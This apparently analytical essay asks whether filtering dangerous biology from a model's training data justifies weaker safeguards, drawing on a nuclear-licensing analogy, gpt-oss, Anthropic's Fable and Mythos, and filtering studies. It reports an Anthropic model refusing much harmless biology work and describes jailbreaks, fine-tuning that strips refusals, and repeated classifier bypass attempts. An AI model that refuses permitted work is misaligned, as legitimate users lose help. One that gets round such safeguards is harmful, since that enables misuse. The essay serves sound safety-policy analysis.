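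This relief mostly reduces assessment work rather than protection, much as a NuScale customer can cite the certified design instead of proving everything again. If the reference model is safe only because of its classifiers, a sibling model without them fails the third condition, even if it is somewhat less capable.

The third condition does require developers to consider how they built the new model, but this can only count against it. A worrying difference can disqualify the model, while better filtering of its training data can't make up for a higher benchmark score, however good the developer's evidence that the score is misleading.

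The second condition also has a weakness, because benchmarks cover only the abilities their designers thought to test. Two models with equal scores may differ in other abilities. A mostly familiar design can still need new analysis, as NuScale's larger module did. The first and third conditions should catch such differences, but only if the developer looks for them.

### Releasing the weights

The largest relief from safeguards available today is permission to publish a model's weights, and most developers make that decision themselves. Publication removes access limits, classifiers and security for the weights all at once. Anyone can then run the model on their own computers, and the developer can't monitor its use, block a user or withdraw the model if someone discovers a new danger. Users can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it further, so that it no longer refuses harmful requests.

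People who download an open model can change it however they like, so its developer has to show that it would remain safe after others had modified it, possibly with tools that don't exist yet. Nuclear regulation has no real equivalent, because the NRC keeps its authority over a plant and its certified design.

Publishing a model's weights can also reduce other developers' duties. Under the EU code, the commitment to protect a model from theft does not apply if a more capable model's weights are already public. This is sensible because a thief would gain little. But if the first developer wrongly judged its model safe to publish, the mistake also removes the requirement to protect later, less capable models.

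### OpenAI's argument for releasing gpt-oss

In one well-documented case, filtered training data was part of the argument for openly releasing OpenAI's gpt-oss models. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025. During pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text, the company had removed some harmful material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, using filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o.

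OpenAI did not ask the public to rely on the filters alone. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, described how the company's researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could:

- They trained it to stop refusing requests.
- For biology, they gave it a web browser and trained it on tasks related to creating threats.
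- For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking challenges in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

Even after this training, gpt-oss-120b performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below High in both areas. It may have been slightly better at biology than other open models of the time, but the researchers found that it did not substantially advance what was already available. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High in either area.

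OpenAI was right to test a modified model, since it could not prevent people from modifying the model after release. Including a browser also mattered, because the knowledge that filtering removes from a model is still available on the internet. A test without web access could have made the filters look more protective than they were.

Still, these results don't show how much the filters contributed. OpenAI did not publish a comparison with an otherwise identical unfiltered model, so gpt-oss might have stayed below High simply because it was less capable overall. OpenAI used the training data to support its case for release, but based the decision on the tests. Its case also relied partly on the fact that similar open models already existed. This kind of argument can show that one more release adds little risk, but not that the overall risk is low.

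### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic took the opposite approach with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) describes them as "the same underlying model". Fable has strong biology and cyber safeguards, and anyone can use it. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, whose safeguards in these areas are more permissive.

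Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* warns that people could misuse Fable to mount wide-reaching cyberattacks or build biological weapons. When a classifier flags a request, the service usually passes it to a weaker model, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology. Anthropic also keeps users' data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse.

These safeguards seem to reduce performance on other work only slightly. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 75.3 percent. A developer that removed a whole field of knowledge during training would probably find it harder to keep the useful parts, and could not restore them for a trusted laboratory by changing a setting.

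| | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Any customer | Approved organisations | Anyone who downloads it |
| Biology and cyber classifiers | Strict | More permissive | None that OpenAI can enforce |
| Can the developer withdraw it? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What the safety case mainly relies on | Safeguards | Vetting and safeguards | Tests of the model's capabilities |

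A product's test results can be misleading when its safeguards hide what the underlying model can do. The original Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks because its classifiers sent those tasks to Opus 4.8. An evaluator who could test only Fable 5 might have concluded that it had no advanced hacking skills, but someone who stole the weights would have had all the skills of Mythos 5. Anyone judging a claim that a model lacks a capability should therefore ask whether the testers had access to the model without its safeguards.

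One of these safeguards failed soon after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were released in June 2026. A jailbreak prompted US export controls, and the models became unavailable. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that they returned at the start of July with a new classifier, which blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases". Anthropic did not have to change the models' underlying abilities to add this protection. If the weights had been open, it could not have recalled the models or added the classifier.

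A 99 percent success rate sounds high, but attackers can try more than once. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of getting through, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

P = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

This gives about 10 percent after ten attempts and 63 percent after 100. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic can ban an account that keeps triggering the classifier. But the calculation shows why the company needs both classifiers and monitoring, and why it has to keep them working for as long as it offers the model.

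Anthropic also adjusts the safeguards over time. It changed Fable 5's biology safeguards to block fewer harmless requests, and later allowed Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Each such change is a small form of relief that may be well justified, but it changes the protection without changing the model, so outsiders who look only at capability thresholds could miss it.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In the essay announcing the pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. That is true of a model like Mythos, which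 has the capability, but the need for better misuse filters would be a much weaker reason to delay releasing a model that never acquired it.

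## Estimating how much safeguard relief designed AI inability could justify

Suppose a developer removes dangerous biology from a language model's training data, then asks for regulatory relief to run the model with fewer safeguards. No regulator appears to handle such requests, and the leading developers' own frameworks do not count filtering as grounds for reducing safeguards. A reviewer could still follow the steps NuScale and the NRC took: state the purpose of each safeguard, check whether the designed inability serves that purpose, look for hazards that the removal creates, and calculate how much protection should remain.

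The developer first has to show that the model lacks the knowledge. Fable 5 would not qualify, because its safeguards only block access to abilities the model still has, even though Bloomberg's headline, *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), suggests designed inability.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch to test whether filtering the training data could prevent them from learning dangerous biology. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

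The two-stage version of the filter first searched every document for specialised terms and passed more than 90 percent without further checks. A small classifier then checked any document with at least two of the terms and removed it if the content looked dangerous. The filter used less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed everything the first stage flagged, about 8 percent of the main training set.

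The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on this test, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a format in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format. Filtering did not noticeably harm their general knowledge or their knowledge of ordinary biology.

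Next, the team tried to teach the models the missing material by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of related scientific text. Filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, over ten times more than safeguards added after training. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the missing material.

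Filtering failed when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions and asked each one with and without a passage containing the answer. The filtered models answered well when given the passage, because filtering had removed facts from their memory without harming their ability to read. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

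O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find such a text could read it without a model. That limits the extra danger, although a model can still explain a text that a novice would not understand.

The team also tried to strengthen the filter by training models on deliberately false biology. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the dangerous material. A developer who adds a second measure to a filter therefore needs to test the two together.

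### A smaller effect at Anthropic

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic. The researchers used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then compared models trained on equal amounts of filtered and unfiltered data. Accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, with no significant loss on other tests.

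This was a drop of 2.9 percentage points. Anthropic described it as a 33 percent reduction because the filter removed a third of the model's margin above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The unfiltered model already scored close to chance, so the experiment could not have shown a large drop. It also did not establish whether fine-tuning could reverse the effect.

In this study, the classifier that best recognised harmful text in a set of artificial documents needed too much compute to run on everything, so the researchers used it to recheck documents that a less compute-intensive classifier had flagged. The combined filter failed, as models trained on the filtered data did slightly better on harmful questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Real web pages probably differed too much from the artificial documents. A reviewer should therefore judge a filter by testing a model trained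 on the data it filtered.

Outsiders can rarely do this. Stella Biderman, one of the Deep Ignorance researchers, told Fortune (2025) that the big AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about how they train their models. A company that wanted relief would have to disclose what it filtered and how, and what an unfiltered model of the same size could do.

### Larger models and the price of undoing a filter

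There is some evidence that filtering works better as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They filtered individual tokens, so a model could still learn from the harmless parts of a mixed page. Their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size.

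*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trend in specialised biology models, which learn patterns in the building blocks of proteins. The team removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. This reduced performance on viral proteins more in larger models and barely changed performance on other proteins.

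But the same study weakens the case for relief. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, using less than $80 of computing time even for the largest model. The researchers also estimated that someone with suitable data could undo the Deep Ignorance filter for under $100.

O'Brien and colleagues had expected the data to be the main obstacle, since the datasets and questions for their benchmark cost over $200,000. That seems plausible for a language model whose attacker needs rare expert knowledge, but most of the data on viral proteins is already public. Filtering compares well with other safeguards for open models, but it can be reversed with few resources, and a reviewer should give that more weight.

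Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found a way to raise it. While training models on filtered text, they periodically adjusted the weights to make the models worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. At 1 billion parameters, a model with ordinary filtering needed about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of one book, to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The model trained with these adjustments needed 2.09 million. This is a large improvement, but it is still only about 20 books.

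These figures are far below the 305 million tokens in Deep Ignorance, partly because the studies measured different abilities. Predicting the next word of a medical paper is easier to relearn than answering questions about specialised facts. Glarou and Jaggi's models were also smaller. A developer who quotes a resistance figure should say which ability the attack had to restore.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach, GRAM, which keeps the dangerous knowledge but stores it separately. GRAM adds a removable module for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, for example, only the virology module learns from it. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting the module worked about as well as filtering. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* explains that four modules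 give 16 combinations from a single training run, so a vetted laboratory could have a version with virology switched on. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model, and warns that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate.

All these models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. An applicant with a large model would therefore need to test that model rather than extrapolate from the smaller ones.

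### Matching each safeguard to its purpose

The table applies to a filtered model that people use through the developer's own service. Its recommendations are judgements based on the experiments above.

| Safeguard | Purpose | Does the inability serve it? | Drop, reduce or keep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse classifier | Stop the model from giving dangerous help in a conversation | Largely, if the answer would come from the model's memory; no, if a user or search tool supplies the information | Reduce for ordinary questions; keep for uploaded files and search results |
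| Monitoring | Find misuse that other safeguards miss, including patterns across many conversations | No | Keep |
| User vetting | Limit dangerous knowledge to people with a legitimate need | Yes, as long as the model has none to share | Drop for ordinary use; keep for fine-tuning and for versions with the knowledge restored |
| Weight security | Stop thieves from running the model without its safeguards | Partly, because a thief gets less but may restore the rest cheaply | Reduce slightly, and only if the model has no other dangerous capability |
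| Incident response | Limit the harm after a failure, for example by suspending accounts and fixing the weakness | No | Keep |

A developer relaxing its classifier needs to decide which questions count as ordinary. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), from the biosecurity group SecureBio, describes one possible scheme. It sorts 542 test prompts into three tiers: harmless or nearly harmless biology that everyone should be able to ask about, riskier research that should be open to verified scientists, and a narrow set of topics that developers should restrict. Relief could begin with the first tier, because that is where mistaken refusals do the most damage and mistaken answers do the least.

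Monitoring should stay because some users already have the knowledge the model lacks. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) discusses five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. An expert may need a model only for the routine parts of a project, such as analysing data or writing code, and a model can do those without knowing any dangerous biology. Monitoring may also reveal that the developer's claim of inability was wrong.

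Vetting would cover far fewer users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer give trusted users a filtered model with access to a database of sensitive information, and withhold the database from everyone else. With GRAM, the developer would vet only the people who use a version with the virology module. But if the developer stores that module with the rest of the weights, a thief could take both, and the developer would have no case for weaker security.

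### An illustrative estimate

How much weaker could the remaining safeguards be? A simple model treats the risk of each attempt at misuse as the product of two chances:

risk per attempt = (chance of passing the safeguards) × (chance of real help)

The numbers here are invented. Suppose that 1 percent of attempts get past an unfiltered model's safeguards, and that the model gives real help in 10 percent of those cases. The risk that an attempt yields real help is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in 1,000.

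If filtering cuts the chance of real help from 0.1 to 0.01, the safeguards could let through ten times as many attempts without raising the risk. Letting through 10% of attempts instead of 1% would keep the risk at 0.001, since 0.1 × 0.01 equals 0.01 × 0.1.

That assumes the knowledge stays out. Suppose instead that in a fifth of attempts, the attacker restores the full capability by fine-tuning the model or supplying the missing text. The average chance of real help is then:

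0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.028

The safeguards can now be only 0.1 ÷ 0.028 ≈ 3.6 times weaker. In general, if h₀ is the chance of help without filtering, h₁ the chance with it, and q the share of attempts that restore the capability, the permitted relief is:

R = h₀ ÷ [q·h₀ + (1 − q)·h₁]

| Share of attempts that restore the capability | Average chance of real help | How much weaker the safeguards could be | The same, with a perfect filter (h₁ = 0) |
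|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.010 | 10 times | No limit |
| 1% | 0.011 | 9.2 times | 100 times |
| 5% | 0.015 | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 20% | 0.028 | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 50% | 0.055 | 1.8 times | 2 times |

Even a perfect filter cannot justify relief greater than 1/q, where q is the share of attempts that restore the capability. If a fifth of attempts succeed, safeguards can be at most five times weaker. A developer in that position would gain more by making restoration harder, perhaps with suppression like Glarou and Jaggi's, than by filtering out the last few dangerous documents.

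The formula also shows why a filter alone is a weak argument for publishing a model's weights. Publication raises the chance of getting past the safeguards from 0.01 to 1, so keeping the risk at 0.001 would require the average chance of real help to be 0.001 or less. Even with a perfect filter, no more than 1 percent of attempts could restore the capability. That is hard to believe if restoration costs less than $100, unless the necessary data is very difficult to obtain. But a model that had only a 0.001 chance of giving real help without a filter would already meet the target, and OpenAI mostly argued for releasing gpt-oss on this basis.

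A modest filter would justify little relief. If Anthropic's 2025 result meant that real help also fell by a third, from 0.1 to about 0.067, the safeguards could be 1.5 times weaker, or 1.4 times if a fifth of attempts restored the capability. Even this much relief is uncertain, because multiple-choice scores may not translate into real help this directly.

The calculation treats passing the safeguards and restoring the capability as unrelated, although the same skilled people are likely to manage both. Suppose that the developer takes the full 3.6-fold relief, so that 3.6 percent of attempts get through on average. If the fifth of attempts that restore the capability get through 10 percent of the time, and the rest only 2 percent, the risk is:

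0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0022

This is more than twice the original risk, even though the average pass rate equals what the simple formula allows. Weaker safeguards may also attract more attempts. If they doubled the number of attempts, the developer would have to halve the relief to keep the total risk the same.

Nobody has good measurements of these quantities, least of all q, so the estimate is more useful for finding the assumption that matters most than for choosing a setting. A reviewer should ask what value of q would make the requested relief unacceptable, then decide whether the developer's tests rule out that value.

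### Hazards that filtering creates

NuScale's cooling loop worked as intended but created a new hazard by separating boron from the water. Removing knowledge from a model can also have side effects.

The clearest example comes from Rathi and Radford, who trained their models to refuse medical questions but answer ordinary ones. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. A developer might want such a model to refuse dangerous questions as a backup, but removing whole documents would make those refusals less precise. But when the researchers removed only individual tokens, the model refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered one, with no notable increase in other refusals.

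Even the token-filtered models struggled to distinguish topics such as neurology and infectious disease within the missing subject. They could learn to refuse the whole subject, but probably not to discuss one part and refuse another. This is awkward in biology, where a developer would want a model to explain how vaccines work while refusing to help with a weapon.

Filtered models can also give fluent but false answers. One of Rathi and Radford's models responded to a question about dry lips by suggesting cancer or heart disease. A model without knowledge of dangerous biology might similarly give a laboratory worker bad advice about a spill. Misuse tests would probably miss this problem because they measure whether the model helps attackers. An application for relief should include tests of safety advice in the filtered subject.

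O'Brien and colleagues add that filtering seems to work better for keeping out precise knowledge than for shaping behaviour. In earlier studies, models trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into producing it. Filtering may keep a model from knowing how to do something dangerous, but it is much weaker evidence that the model would refuse to try.

### Capability restored from outside

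The reactor analogy is weakest here because a NuScale module relies on gravity and condensation, which nobody can switch off, while a model's ignorance lasts only until someone supplies the missing information. *Deep Ignorance* showed this for text in a prompt, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns of the same problem in any model that learns well from its prompts. Current models often search the web and read long documents in normal use, so by default they can take in the information they lack.

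Fine-tuning is a risk even when the weights stay private. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that researchers removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training by fine-tuning it through OpenAI's commercial service. A developer that offers fine-tuning would have to check customers' training data before it could claim much relief.

Fine-tuning on data from outside the filtered subject can also restore some of the missing ability. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered protein model on laboratory measurements of *non-viral* proteins, its predictions for viral proteins improved enough to close 63 percent of the original gap with the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model still did better when given the same training, but legitimate users could weaken this kind of filter unintentionally. The Wikipedia text in the Deep Ignorance experiment had no such effect, probably because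 it was much less related to the missing knowledge.

Attackers also differ from broken equipment because they search for weak points and share what they find. If a model's weights are public, one skilled person could restore the missing knowledge and post the new version for everyone else. The share of misuse attempts with the full capability could then jump from almost none to almost all. An estimate of misuse risk has to account for an intelligent opponent, whereas NuScale's accident frequencies did not have to because the NRC deals with sabotage under separate security rules.

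Relief would therefore need conditions like those in NuScale's certification, which restricts changes to the features that justified an exemption. If a developer added web search, longer prompts or customer fine-tuning to a filtered model, the relief should lapse until someone had tested the modified system. The developer should also repeat the test as computing becomes cheaper, even if the model stays the same.

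### Relief for one hazard at a time

NuScale's exemption from the electric power rules did not excuse it from building a strong containment. Similarly, filtering biology out of a model's training data gives no reason to relax protections against cyberattacks. This greatly limits what a developer could save on weight security, because the weights contain everything the model has learned. Someone who steals a model that is poor at biology but excellent at hacking can still use it to hack.

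Filtering out a subject may also weaken a model on only part of that subject. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some groups of viruses from a 650-million-parameter model's training data, performance fell mainly for those groups. In their largest model, trained without any viral data, one family accounted for more than three-quarters of the lost ability to predict viral sequences. For some other families, the filter made almost no difference to predictions about the effects of mutations. An average score for "viruses" would hide these differences. The relief should name the hazards that the developer has tested separately and leave the usual safeguards in place for the others.

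### The case for generous relief

Strict safeguards burden people with ordinary questions. In autumn 2026, SecureBio's tracking showed one Anthropic model answering only about 37 percent of harmless biology prompts, a figure that rose to 57 percent in early November. Anthropic had admitted in June that Fable 5's safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal", as CyberScoop reported. A filtered model could answer many harmless biology questions with much less risk.

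Saving on running costs is a weaker reason to relax safeguards than it used to be. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Anthropic's latest filtering system catches harmful prompts more reliably than its predecessor and costs far less to run. As classifiers become cheaper, the main benefit of relaxing them is that fewer legitimate users get blocked.

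Relief could also let more developers publish their models' weights. O'Brien and colleagues list transparency, open research and less concentration of power among the benefits of open models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* adds that restricting publication does not remove the vulnerability to fine-tuning, which closed services share. This is a good reason to control fine-tuning on closed services but a weaker reason to publish weights, because a company can at least inspect the data its customers upload.

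Some developers already claim this kind of relief. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that they have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights openly. A formal process would at least require them to state how much the filter achieved and how much it would cost to undo.

Perhaps the best argument for relief is that developers have little commercial reason to filter without it. Filtering takes effort and may remove useful knowledge, and the filtered model would still need every safeguard that an unfiltered one does. Even modest relief would change that. But it should depend on how the model performs after a serious attempt to restore the capability. Relief for filtering alone would reward developers for running a quick keyword search and stopping there.

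### The case for an independent last layer

In the dispute over emergency planning zones, the ACRS worried that one wrong estimate could weaken two protections at once. A filtered model presents the same problem if its developer uses one list of dangerous topics both to build the filter and to test the result. In *Deep Ignorance*, a language model drew up the filter's list of terms from documents that accompany the WMDP-Bio benchmark. This was reasonable for an experiment, but both the filter and the test could miss a dangerous topic that was absent from those documents. If a developer then relaxed its classifier because of the test result, a third protection would depend on the same list.

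A recent case shows why an independent layer is useful. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI gave the group several versions of the model to test before its November release. With the separate biology classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests in one misuse test, although earlier OpenAI models had refused them. Every version with the full production safeguards refused. OpenAI corrected the model after SecureBio reported the problem. The fault was in the model's trained refusals, and the classifiers would have limited the harm if nobody had noticed it. A filter could fail just as unexpectedly from one version to the next.

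Anthropic has combined the two kinds of protection. Bathgate, in *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’*, reported that the company tried to lower Opus 4.7's cyber skills during development and used the same model to test new cyber safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues recommend using filtering with other defences, as do Rathi and Radford.

A developer could still relax some safeguards. For a model on the developer's own service, monitoring and incident response make a good last layer because they don't depend on the filter being right. With those in place, the developer could relax the classifier by a factor that allows for restored capability. On the figures used here, that factor would be well below ten, and below 3.6 if skilled attackers are also better at getting past the classifier.

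A published model has no such layer, so protection would have to come from outside the model. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the data needed to restore a dangerous capability. Their results offer some support, since their models needed data from a particular viral family to predict its proteins well. But controls on new data would do little to restrict viral sequences that are already public.
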